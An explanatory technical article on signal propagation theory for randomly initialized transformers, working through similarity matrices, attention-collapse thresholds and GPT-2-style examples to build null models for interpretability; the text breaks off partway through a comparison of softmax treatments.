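# Predicting representational structure in untrained transformers from signal propagation theory

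## Untrained transformers, similarity matrices and null models

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each one into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and produces a score for every token that might come next. The layers' computations depend on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights start out random, and a transformer whose weights have not yet been adjusted is called an untrained or randomly initialized transformer, or the step-0 model.

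The internal vectors of an untrained transformer already have structure. Their lengths and the angles between them change from layer to layer in ways that depend on the network's design. Signal propagation theory is a set of equations for those changes, averaged over the random initial weights. Researchers developed it mainly to find out which networks would train. It is also useful in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because someone who finds a pattern in a trained model needs to know whether it was there before training.

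### One transformer block

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which gives a vector with d entries, where d is the model's width. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the layers that follow as a series of additions to this vector. The running total for each token, which is its embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far, is called the residual stream. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP, and each of these computes an output from the stream and adds it back. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token.

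Attention is the only step at which information passes between tokens. To compute the attention score, which determines how much token s draws on token t, the layer multiplies the vector of s by a query matrix and the vector of t by a key matrix, takes their inner product, and divides by √d. A softmax function turns the scores for s into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then averages the tokens' vectors using these weights and multiplies the result by two more matrices (value and output) to get the output for s. Real models run several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In GPT-type models, a causal mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so each token averages only over itself and earlier tokens.

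The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, treats each token on its own. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Normalization rescales a token's vector so that its average squared entry is one; LayerNorm, the usual version, also subtracts the vector's mean. Pre-norm models normalize the input to each layer and leave the residual stream alone, while post-norm models such as BERT normalize the stream after each addition. In the pre-norm form, as Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, writes it, one block with a single head comes to two lines, where h is the residual stream and A the attention weights:

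```
h_s  ←  h_s + W_O W_V · Σ_t A_st norm(h_t)
h_s  ←  h_s + W_2 · ReLU(W_1 · norm(h_s))
```

Random initialization fills each of these matrices with independent draws from a distribution centred on zero, usually a Gaussian. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard recipes, which use a variance of about 1/n for a matrix with n inputs, or 2/n if a ReLU follows. They scale the variance this way because a sum of n terms with variance 1/n stays about the same size however large n is. The seed of the random number generator determines the draw, so two models with different seeds have different weights from the same distribution.

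### The similarity matrix, q, p and rho

Take three tokens in a toy model of width 4, with the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2, 0). The inner products of all pairs, each vector with itself included, divided by the width, make up the similarity matrix, or Gram matrix:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

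The average of the diagonal is q, the typical squared length: (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33. The average of the entries off the diagonal is p, the typical inner product of two different tokens: (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.5. Their ratio rho = p/q is 0.375. It stands for the cosine similarity of a typical pair, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. (Strictly, the three separate cosines here are 0.5, 0 and 0.71, with an average of 0.40. The two figures agree when all the vectors have the same length, as they do right after normalization.)

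Two numbers can describe the whole matrix only if every token has the same length and every pair has the same inner product. Alekseev assumes this. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, justify it for fresh random embeddings, whose lengths are nearly equal and whose cosines are of order 1/√d, or roughly 0.04 at width 512. Real inputs fit the assumption less well, but the fit seems to improve with depth. When Alekseev passed CIFAR-100 images through an untrained vision transformer, the relative spread of lengths and inner products across positions shrank from layer to layer. A causal mask is a harder problem because early tokens average over few others.

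Within-sequence similarity compares tokens from the same input, and across-sequence similarity compares tokens from different inputs. A model can have high similarity of one kind and low similarity of the other.

### Why a random network is predictable

Multiplying two vectors x and y by the same random n-by-n matrix W preserves their normalized inner product on average, if the entries of W are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n. Entry i of Wx is the sum of W_ij x_j over j, and entry i of Wy is the sum of W_ij y_j. When these two sums are multiplied, the terms that pair two different weights average to zero. The expected product is therefore the sum of x_j y_j divided by n, which is the normalized inner product of x and y. A single entry gives a very noisy estimate of this value, but each row of W is a separate draw, so the normalized inner product after the layer averages n independent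 estimates.

For a vector with q = 1, the new q has a standard deviation of √(2/n). That is 0.71 at width 4, where the prediction is nearly useless, but 0.06 at width 512 and 0.02 at width 4,096. Physicists call this self-averaging. The entries inside one wide random network are distributed like a single entry across many random networks, so an average over all possible weights also describes a particular wide network.

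The same argument explains why the similarity matrix is the right quantity to track. Given the vectors at one layer of a fully connected network, the outputs of the next random matrix are Gaussian, and their covariance is proportional to the similarity matrix of those vectors. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) uses this fact in its derivation. Because a Gaussian random matrix has no preferred direction, nothing else about the vectors matters, and one layer's similarity matrix is enough to compute the next layer's.

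Radford Neal proved the original wide-network result in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer, in what *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls the seminal work of the field. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, extended the result to networks with attention, skip connections and layer normalization. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, showed that for networks without abrupt nonlinearities, the error in a predicted inner product falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. A restricted extension of their framework covers attention-type layers.

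Infinite-width predictions become less accurate with depth because the small errors of each layer accumulate. For a plain ReLU network without residual connections or normalization, Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about 5 times depth over width. With 24 layers of width 1,024, the squared length is typically off by a factor of 1.4. Normalization would remove the error in length but not in angles. In Li and colleagues' simulations with 150 layers of width 150, two inputs became parallel faster than the infinite-width equations predict. Language models are usually much wider than they are deep, which reduces these errors.

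The other is attention, where each score is an inner product divided by √d rather than d, so it does not converge to its mean as the width grows. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) proved in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* that with a finite number of heads, the scores stay random even at infinite width, and the layer's output is Gaussian only when conditioned on them. Earlier theory avoided this by dividing by d, which sends every score to zero, but hardly anyone builds models that way. A theory that keeps √d needs another source of averaging, and Giorlandino and Goldt use long sequences.

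### Pairs of inputs in random MLPs

The method itself goes back to Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They studied fully connected networks with random weights of variance σw²/n and random biases (constants added to each unit) of variance σb², and followed a single input through the layers. With φ for the nonlinearity, z for a standard Gaussian variable and E for the average over it, the squared length obeys

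q(next layer) = σw² · E[φ(√q · z)²] + σb².

For φ = tanh, simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer matched this curve well, and q often settled at a fixed value q* within four layers. Poole and colleagues then sent two inputs through the same network. The inner product follows a similar equation, with a pair of correlated Gaussians in place of z. The correlation between the two inputs settled more slowly than q, taking about 20 layers.

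The value at which the similarity between two inputs settles depends on χ1 = σw² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²], the factor by which the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs grows in one layer. If χ1 is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime and all inputs end up parallel, because the biases are the same for every input and dominate when the weights are small. If χ1 is above 1, the network is in the chaotic regime, and even nearly identical inputs separate until their similarity reaches a fixed value below 1.

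Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used this to predict whether a network can be trained. If χ1 = 0.9, the remaining difference between two inputs shrinks by about a tenth per layer, which gives a characteristic depth of −1/ln 0.9, or 9.5 layers. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that training worked up to roughly six times the characteristic depth, or 57 layers in this example. They observed this factor of six but had no explanation for it. Their theory also left out unbounded activation functions such as ReLU and all architectures that are not fully connected.

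For transformers, Noci and colleagues compared two tokens of one sequence instead of two separate inputs. The counterpart of the ordered regime is rank collapse, in which all token vectors point in nearly the same direction.

Almost all of this work was about trainability. But Poole and colleagues also remarked in their discussion that random networks could serve as a "null model" for judging what is special about trained ones, and interpretability researchers now need such a model.

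### Features, latents and null models

In interpretability, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this is legal language". Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside the network). This approach is based on the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* as x = Σ a_j f_j. Under this hypothesis, an activation x is a sum of feature directions f_j weighted by coefficients a_j, with many more directions than dimensions and most of the coefficients zero at any one time.

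A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as a token's position in the text. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but this doesn't show that training the model put it there.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search for features without specifying in advance which properties to look for. An SAE is a small network whose encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and whose decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Each number is a latent, which researchers often interpret as a feature. Korznikov and colleagues train SAEs with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for every dimension of the activations.

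There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so language models label them. One model receives text on which a latent is active and writes an explanation, and a model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how good those predictions are. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the "fuzzing" version, in which the predicting model receives text with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens.

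A null model is a comparison system that lacks the property being tested but keeps certain other properties. Heap and colleagues randomize the transformer and train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it as usual, which tests whether a good score requires a trained transformer. Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained transformer and freeze parts of the SAE at random values, which tests whether a good score requires a fully trained SAE. An SAE could pass one test and fail the other.

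### Where structure comes from before training

Some structure comes from the architecture and is the same for every random draw of the weights. For example, under a causal mask the first token averages over only its own vector, while the hundredth averages over a hundred.

Some of the similarity between sequences comes from the inputs and embeddings. A token that occurs twice gets the same embedding both times, even if the embedding table is random, and a few tokens are very common in real text. Sequences that share tokens therefore start out partly similar. To exclude this effect, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) replaces the embeddings with random Gaussian vectors of the same mean and spread. Heap and colleagues use a related control, which gives a token a new random vector each time it occurs.

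The rest comes from the particular random draw and differs from seed to seed. If all token vectors drift towards a common direction, or an untrained model prefers one output token, the draw determines which direction or token. Signal propagation theory averages over draws, so it can predict the strength of such an effect but not the direction or token.

To interpret a measurement on a trained model, a researcher needs to know what it would have been with no learning. For example, an average cosine similarity of 0.6 between the tokens of a sentence at layer 20 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was 0.1 or 0.6 at step 0. "No learning" can also mean different things. One of Heap and colleagues' null models is the true step-0 checkpoint. Another redraws every weight but matches the mean and variance of each trained matrix, so it keeps the scale that training produced. A third also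 keeps the trained embeddings, which contain a good deal of what the model has learned about words.

A researcher can estimate the missing baseline value by building the untrained model with several seeds and measuring each one, or calculate it from equations. The equations require assumptions about uniform attention and equal lengths that sampling doesn't, but they also show how the value depends on depth, weight scale and context length, which a handful of samples cannot.

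## Reading the starting conditions off a real model

Signal propagation theory doesn't need the weights of a particular model. It needs the distribution they came from and a few facts about the architecture, nearly all of which are in the model's configuration file and initialization code. Take the small GPT-2-style model from *Transformers Are Born Biased*, with 12 blocks, 12 heads and a width of 768, and assume GPT-2's usual standard deviation of 0.02 for every weight matrix. Its settings translate as follows:

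| Setting | What the equations use | GPT-2-style value |
|---|---|---|
| Width and weight variance | Their product | 768 × 0.02² = 0.307 |
| MLP hidden width | The same product for the second MLP matrix | 3,072 × 0.02² = 1.23 |
| Number of heads | Length of each query and key vector | 768 / 12 = 64 |
| Context length | How many tokens attention averages over | 1,024 |
| Depth | How often to repeat the update | 12 blocks |
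| Activation function | An average over Gaussian inputs | GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU |
| Normalization | Where q returns to 1 | Before each layer |
| Residual scaling | Factors on the stream and on each layer's output | 1 and 1 |
| Mask | Which tokens are visible to each token | Causal |
| Embedding scale | Starting value of q | 0.02² = 0.0004 |

Dropout, which zeroes random entries during training, belongs on the list only if the model runs in training mode.

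### Converting the weight scale

Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, write the weight variance of a matrix with n inputs as C/n and keep C fixed as the width grows. C, the number of inputs times the weight variance, is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a normalized inner product. The embedding table doesn't follow the 1/n scaling, because a token selects a single row and there is no sum over n terms.

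In the MLP, each hidden unit computes a sum of 768 products. With normalized inputs, this sum has variance 768 × 0.0004 = 0.307 and standard deviation 0.55, so most inputs to GELU lie between −1.1 and 1.1. This scale affects the cosine similarity because GELU's shape changes with the size of its input, whereas with ReLU and no biases the scale would cancel out.

An attention score involves two random matrices. Each query entry and each key entry has variance 0.307, so their product has variance 0.307², or 0.094. Summing 64 such products multiplies the variance by 64, and dividing the sum by √64 brings it back to 0.094, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.307. This is easy to mix up with the MLP value of 0.307, which is a variance. Dinan and colleagues show that the scores are Gaussian up to corrections of order one over the head size, here 1/64.

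Giorlandino and Goldt compare this standard deviation with the square root of the log of the context length:

β = 0.307 / √(ln 1024) = 0.307 / 2.63 ≈ 0.12

For normalized, nearly orthogonal tokens, attention concentrates on a few tokens once β exceeds √2 (about 1.41), although in finite contexts the change begins gradually at around 0.7. A β of 0.12 is far below both, so attention starts out nearly uniform. If the scores are uncorrelated, the softmax formula in *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) gives the attention weights a relative variance of e^(0.094) − 1, so a typical weight differs from the uniform value of 1/1,024 by about 31%.

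At this width and context length, β would reach 0.7 with a weight standard deviation of about 0.05, and 1.41 with about 0.07. Greater width also raises β. If the standard deviation stays at 0.02, C grows in proportion to the width. At width 4,096, C is 1.64 and β is 0.62, and at width 8,192, β is 1.24. The conclusion that attention starts nearly uniform therefore holds for small GPT-2-style models but may not hold for large ones. Dividing the 768-wide model's scores by 64 instead of √64, as the μP recipe for scaling up models prescribes, would lower β to about 0.015.

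This arithmetic is worth redoing even when a paper reports β. Giorlandino and Goldt report a β of about 0.02 for a model of width 600 with the Hugging Face library's standard initialization, but their own definition gives about 0.1 if the weight standard deviation is 0.02. Both values lead to the same conclusion here.

The embedding scale matters even in a pre-norm model, because the first normalization removes it from the block's input but leaves the residual stream at q = 0.0004. If we replace GELU with ReLU to simplify the arithmetic, the first MLP adds 1.23 × 0.307/2 = 0.19 to q, over 400 times the starting value. GPT-2's original recipe also divides the standard deviation of the matrices that write to the stream by the square root of the number of layers, here √24. The first MLP then adds about 0.008, or 20 times the starting value. In both cases, the token's own embedding is a small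 part of the stream after one block.

### Choosing what goes to infinity

Nobody has an exact formula for the average of a softmax over 1,024 correlated random scores. Each theory therefore lets some quantity go to infinity so that the randomness averages out, and the choice of quantity determines which effects the equations can describe.

Most existing theory lets the width go to infinity while the depth stays fixed, according to the review in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026). In *Infinite attention* (2020), Hron, Bahri and colleagues derived this limit for attention at a fixed sequence length. The attention scores stay random under the usual √d divisor, so every entry of a head's output depends on the same random attention weights. In their simulation at width 1,000, the output of a single head was clearly non-Gaussian, but the output of 100 heads was close to Gaussian. They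 proved that the output becomes exactly Gaussian if the number of heads also goes to infinity.

Both versions of this limit simplify attention. With the √d divisor, Hron and colleagues get closed formulas for the similarity matrix (the "kernel" in this literature) only by replacing softmax with the identity function. Dividing by d lets them keep softmax, but with independent query and key weights it turns attention into a plain average over tokens. The error bounds that Agazzi and colleagues prove for attention layers also use this kind of divisor. Plain averaging is a reasonable approximation at β = 0.12, but it can't describe concentrated attention.

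*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that widening a model by adding heads leads to a different limit than widening it by enlarging them. If the number of heads goes to infinity at a fixed head size, each head keeps its own random attention pattern, but the average over heads becomes predictable. If the head size goes to infinity instead, stable training requires dividing the attention scores by the head size, and all heads end up identical. In vision transformers after 2,500 training steps, the variance of attention across heads fell as one over the head size squared with this divisor, but didn't fall when the divisor was the square root of the head size.

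Of these two limits, infinitely many heads better matches an untrained GPT-2-style model, which uses the square-root divisor. But the model has only twelve heads, and averaging over them still leaves 1/√12, or 29%, of a single head's variation. Bordelon and colleagues also keep the sequence length fixed, so their equations still contain averages of softmax over all the scores in a sequence, which generally require numerical sampling.

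Giorlandino and Goldt avoid the sampling by letting the context length go to infinity along with the width, at fixed β. Below the threshold, the softmax denominator then sums over so many tokens that it settles at its average, which reduces the update of q and p to a short formula. The formula is least accurate between β = 0.7 and 1.41, and under a causal mask it describes only late tokens. Below the threshold, it also makes all attention outputs identical, while a real average over 1,024 tokens keeps some differences.

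### Why fluctuations grow with depth over width

All of these equations treat inner products as exact, but in a real network errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a network of width n, each random matrix adds an independent error with variance of order 1/n, so the total variance after L layers is of order L/n. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, this ratio goes to zero and the theory predicts no fluctuations.

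In *The Shaped Transformer*, Noci, Li and colleagues (2023) let depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio. The similarity of two tokens then stays random and follows a stochastic differential equation, which combines a steady drift with accumulating noise. The distribution predicted by this equation agreed well with simulations of networks with 150 layers of width 200.

Residual connections reduce the noise. Noci and colleagues multiply each layer's output by a factor γ and shrink the stream to keep its total variance constant. In their calculation for MLP layers, this multiplies both the drift and the variance of the noise by γ², as if the network had a smaller ratio of depth to width. If γ is 1/√L, the total variance of the noise is of order L × (1/L) × (1/n), which is 1/n at any depth. The token vectors still move randomly in that case, but their inner products fluctuate little because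 they average over many entries. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) describes the vectors' motion at infinite depth.

An ordinary pre-norm model behaves similarly without any special scaling. Dinan and colleagues show that q grows roughly linearly with depth, so the twentieth layer adds only about a twentieth of what is already in the stream. By a rough calculation, the relative noise variance then grows with the logarithm of depth rather than linearly.

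The equations for the shaped transformer don't apply directly to GPT-2, because Noci and colleagues keep the attention matrix close to the identity, tie the softmax temperature to the width and leave out LayerNorm to get a well-behaved limit. Their result is more useful for judging how large the fluctuations might be. A GPT-2-style model has 24 attention and MLP layers and a width of 768, a depth-to-width ratio of 0.03, so the infinite-width equations should be a good first approximation. The infinite-context formula is a practical choice for late tokens in a 1,024-token context, but for a ten-token prompt it is better to follow the whole similarity matrix.

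### The starting matrix for random tokens and real text

The equations also need a similarity matrix to start from. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an idealized matrix in which the tokens form a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions. Attention without a mask treats all tokens alike, so the expected matrix keeps this form from layer to layer. For 1,024 tokens, two numbers, q and p, therefore replace 524,800 separate ones. The paper also gives an example in which tokens that start without this symmetry move towards it.

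Random tokens fit the assumption well. *Transformers Are Born Biased* draws its tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of about 50,000. In a sequence of 1,024 such tokens, only about 10 of the 523,776 pairs are copies of the same token, and the other pairs are nearly orthogonal.

Real text repeats tokens much more often than random sequences do. Kedia and colleagues estimate the effect from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. For a vocabulary of size V, they get a starting similarity of π²/(18 ln² V) + 2/9, or 0.23 for 50,000 tokens. Most of this is the constant 2/9, which appears to come from BERT's segment embeddings, extra vectors that mark which of two passages a token belongs to. GPT-style models don't have these. For word embeddings alone, the similarity is the probability that two tokens match, π²/(6 ln² V), or about 0.014. That gives about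 7,000 matching pairs in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, compared with 10 for random tokens. The similarity matrix is mostly values near 0 with scattered values of 1, which the average doesn't show.

Topics affect an untrained model only through repeated tokens. Untrained embeddings for "cat" and "kitten" are as unrelated as those for any other two words, but an article about cats uses "cat" many times. Two tokens from the same text are therefore more likely to match than two tokens from different texts, which makes within-sequence similarity higher than across-sequence similarity even before training.

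Learned position embeddings add another source of similarity. In the formula of Dinan and colleagues, each entry of the starting matrix has one term for matching tokens and another for matching positions. If both kinds of embedding have the same variance, two copies of a word in one sequence have a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 1. Two different words at the same position in different sequences also have a similarity of 0.5. Rotary position encoding acts inside attention, so models that use it don't have the position term.

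It is easy to replace the idealized matrix with a measured one. Run a sample of real text through the embedding step only, including any position vectors, and collect the vectors x_t that enter the first block. For a sequence of T tokens with mean vector m,

```
q = average of |x_t|² / d
p = (T · |m|² / d − q) / (T − 1)
```

The second line gives the average over all pairs of different tokens without computing each pair. The across-sequence value is the inner product of two sequences' mean vectors, divided by d. These values replace the idealized q and p. Measuring them is essential for a null model that keeps trained embeddings.

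If the individual entries vary a lot around q and p, it is better to start from the full matrix XXᵀ/d, where the rows of X are the token vectors. The equations of Dinan and colleagues accept any such matrix. When attention is nearly uniform and has no mask, it adds the same amount to every entry, which is the average entry of the normalized matrix times the product of C for the value and output matrices. That product is 0.094 in the GPT-2-style model if the output matrix also has a standard deviation of 0.02. The MLP update then applies to each entry separately.

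The detail needed depends on the prediction. Kedia and colleagues use a single average similarity, and on real text their formulas predicted the sizes of activations and gradients with a mean error of 6.8%. The predictions stayed within 10% in models of up to 768 layers. But these sizes are averages over many tokens. Predicting the similarity of two particular tokens, such as two copies of a word, requires starting from the full matrix.

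## Carrying token similarity through an attention layer

An attention layer first updates the starting similarity matrix by mixing the tokens' vectors. Without a causal mask, every token can attend to every other, and q and p are enough to describe the update.

Let A_ts be the weight that token t gives to token s, and let one random matrix stand for the value and output matrices together. That matrix multiplies every normalized inner product by the same constant, which cancels in the cosine similarity, so the formulas below leave it out. The normalized inner product of the outputs for tokens t and t′ is a double sum of A_ts · A_t′u times the inner product of s and u, over all s and u. That inner product is q if s and u are the same token and p otherwise. Because each token's weights sum to one, the double sum shrinks to

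```
p + (q − p) · Σ_s A_ts A_t′s
```

For t = t′, the remaining sum is the participation ratio Y, the sum of a token's squared attention weights. It equals 1/T when attention is even over T tokens and 1 when all of it goes to one token, so 1/Y is roughly the number of tokens that matter. For two different tokens, the sum measures how far their attention patterns overlap. If M stands for this overlap, the update is

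```
q′ = p + (q − p) · Y
p′ = p + (q − p) · M
ρ′ = p′ / q′
```

Extra heads don't change ρ′. Their value matrices are independent, so their contributions to q′ and p′ add up. Y and M are hard to find because they depend on a softmax over random scores.

### Uniform attention and rank collapse

If attention is exactly uniform, Y and M are both 1/T and every token receives the same average, so the output similarity is 1 regardless of the input similarity. The three toy tokens from the first section, which had q = 1.33 and p = 0.5, average to (1, 1, 1, 1/3). This average has a normalized squared length of 0.78, which matches 0.5 + 0.83/3.

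The output vectors can also be much shorter than the inputs. For orthogonal tokens, q′ is q/T, so with 1,024 tokens the outputs are 1/32 as long as the inputs. Their length matters once a residual connection adds them to the stream.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that stacks of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs can collapse extremely fast. They measured the residual r, the size of what remains after subtracting the best single vector from all tokens. After L layers,

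```
r_L  ≤  c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L)
```

where c grows with the size of the weights and the number of heads. If c = 1 and r starts at 0.1, the bound is 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three.

The cube arises because the residual, each token's deviation from a vector shared by all tokens, enters each layer three times. The terms that matter in the attention scores are products of two residuals, because softmax is unaffected by anything that raises all of a token's scores equally. The resulting weights then average the residuals, which adds the third factor. More similar tokens therefore produce more uniform attention, which makes the tokens even more similar.

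The bound guarantees collapse only for small residuals, and real models start with large ones. By a rough calculation, a GPT-2-style layer with 12 heads has a c above 20, and 1,024 normalized tokens have a residual of about 700 in the norm that Dong and colleagues use. The bound becomes useful only when the residual is down to around 0.2. In their experiments, though, attention-only versions of standard models collapsed well outside the guaranteed range, both before and after training. The uniform-attention formula explains the collapse at initialization more simply, because a single layer causes most of it when the query and key weights are small.

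The proof in "Attention Is Not All You Need" splits a multi-head network into paths that each pass through one head per layer. With H heads and L layers there are H^L such paths, but tokens become alike along each path so quickly that adding more paths doesn't prevent the collapse. Skip connections add shorter paths, including one that bypasses every layer and leaves the input intact.

Noci and colleagues showed that when all tokens collapse to the same vector, the gradients of the query and key matrices are zero. These matrices affect the output only by changing the attention weights, and every weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so changing the weights has no effect. Under uniform attention, the query gradient depends on the covariance of the tokens around their mean, which is zero after collapse, while the value gradient depends on the mean token and remains nonzero.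 In their untrained post-norm networks, query and key gradients shrank with depth while value gradients grew.

When Noci and colleagues trained post-norm models of increasing depth to translate German into English, the deeper models had more trouble escaping the collapse, even though their first layers had not collapsed and still received gradients.

### Random scores and the Random Energy Model

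Real attention scores vary, and with large enough query and key weights, a few scores can dominate the softmax. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate when this happens by treating each row of the attention matrix as a Random Energy Model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981 to describe disordered materials. The model gives each state of a system a random Gaussian energy and a probability proportional to the exponential of minus that energy divided by the temperature. This is a softmax, with tokens as the states and attention scores as the negative energies.

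Attention scores differ from Derrida's energies in being correlated. For normalized, orthogonal tokens their standard deviation is β√(ln T), by the definition of β. In general, two scores in the same row have a covariance proportional to qp, and each has a variance proportional to q². The shared part shifts the whole row and cancels in the softmax. What remains behaves like independent scores with standard deviation

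```
s = β · √(q(q − p) · ln T)
```

A counting argument then gives the threshold. Of T Gaussian scores, about T·e^(−x²/2) lie near x standard deviations above the mean, ignoring slowly varying factors, and each contributes e^(sx) to the softmax denominator. The product of the two is largest at x = s. But the highest of T scores is only about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above the mean. If s is smaller than that, many tokens have scores in the region that matters, and attention spreads over them. If s is larger, the region is empty and the few highest scores make up most of the sum. Setting s = √(2 ln T) gives

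```
β_c = √( 2 / (q(q − p)) )
```

which is √2 for normalized, orthogonal tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt derive the same threshold with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. It also gives the average participation ratio for infinitely long contexts:

```
Y = 0               if β < β_c
Y = 1 − β_c / β     if β > β_c
```

They argue, again approximately, that the overlap M goes to zero on both sides of the threshold, because different tokens have different favourites. Then p′ = p, and the similarity after the layer is

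```
ρ′ = ρ / ((1 − ρ) · Y + ρ)
```

The assumption that the overlap vanishes is less likely to hold for tokens that are already similar. They have similar queries, so in a finite context they will often attend most to the same tokens.

This threshold applies only if the scores are random with respect to the tokens. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that the top few of T Gaussian scores are only about 1/√(2 ln T) standard deviations apart, so scaling the scores by √(ln T) is enough to separate them. Their main model instead sets the query and key matrices to the identity, so that a score is the cosine similarity of two tokens times a scale factor. Before scaling, a token's score with itself then exceeds its other scores by a fixed margin of 1 − ρ. For it to outweigh the other T − 1 scores, the scale factor has to reach about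 ln T/(1 − ρ), which is 9.9 for 1,024 tokens with ρ = 0.3. Above this point each token attends to itself, so the layer leaves the tokens unchanged.

Scores based on similarity can also concentrate attention at a much lower sharpness than random scores. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) repeatedly applies a layer with similarity-based scores, using as many dimensions as tokens and no attention from a token to itself. Tokens that happen to be slightly similar attend to each other, which makes them more similar, until they form tight clusters. In the paper's simulations, attention stayed diffuse at a sharpness of 0.4 but had concentrated at 0.8. Fixed random scores for 4,096 tokens would need a sharpness of about 4.1 in the same units.

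An ordinary untrained transformer draws separate query and key matrices in every layer, so it has no built-in tendency to give similar tokens higher attention weights. The random-score threshold therefore applies to a model at step 0. A model that starts with tied query and key matrices would need a different calculation.

### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Take normalized tokens with a similarity of 0.3 and a β of 2:

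```
β_c = √(2 / 0.7)                = 1.69
Y   = 1 − 1.69 / 2              = 0.155
ρ′  = 0.3 / (0.7 · 0.155 + 0.3) = 0.73
```

On average, then, each token draws on the equivalent of six or seven others, however long the context is. Its output differs from its neighbours' because they draw on different tokens, but token similarity has still more than doubled in one layer.

The threshold also rises with similarity. If the outputs go through normalization and straight into another attention layer with the same β, the new threshold is √(2/0.27), or about 2.7. β is below this threshold in the second layer, so the similarity goes to 1. An attention-only stack can therefore start above the threshold and still end in rank collapse two layers later.

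Below the threshold, attention averages over so many tokens that all outputs point in the same direction, which is called rank collapse. Above it, the outputs keep some of their differences, but the attention weights concentrate on a few tokens. This is called entropy collapse because a concentrated distribution has low Shannon entropy. A head in this regime can look selective on an attention map, although the random weights alone determine which tokens it selects.

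Giorlandino and Goldt found that entropy collapse is harder to reverse through training than rank collapse. They varied the initial query and key weights of one-layer transformers and trained them to fill in masked words in TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. With small weights, the models developed varied attention patterns and learned well. With large weights, the attention entropy quickly fell to near zero and the test loss stayed high. A skip connection can preserve differences between tokens when attention averages them away, but it can't spread out attention that is already concentrated. They therefore recommend initializing the query and key weights below the entropy collapse threshold and using strong skip connections.

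This advice seems to conflict with Giorlandino and Goldt's own gradient calculation, in which query and key gradients vanish below the threshold in long contexts even if the tokens differ. The calculation extends Noci and colleagues' result for identical tokens, and simulations with 2,048 to 8,192 tokens were consistent with it. Giorlandino and Goldt resolve the conflict by noting that the calculation assumes all token vectors have the same length and all pairs are equally similar. The embeddings receive gradients through the skip connections from the first training step, and the resulting updates break that symmetry.

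### Finite contexts and three treatments of the softmax

The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinite context. In a finite context, the change starts at about β_c/2 because Y is more sensitive to extreme scores than the softmax denominator. The denominator is a sum of exponentials of the scores, while Y also depends on the sum of the squared exponentials. Squaring an exponential doubles its exponent, so the sum of squares behaves like a denominator with twice the β and reaches its threshold at β_c/2. Above that point, a few high scores can make up much of Y while many tokens still contribute to the denominator.

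When β is exactly β_c/2, Y is about 1/√T, or 0.03 for 1,024 tokens. A starting similarity of 0.3 becomes roughly 0.94, whereas the infinite-context formula gives 1. The difference grows as β approaches β_c.

Theories of signal propagation have treated the softmax in three ways. The first, used by Noci and colleagues, is to replace it with uniform weights. This approximation works well at small β and was close in their simulations at widths of about 512, but it makes every layer collapse completely and excludes entropy collapse by assumption.

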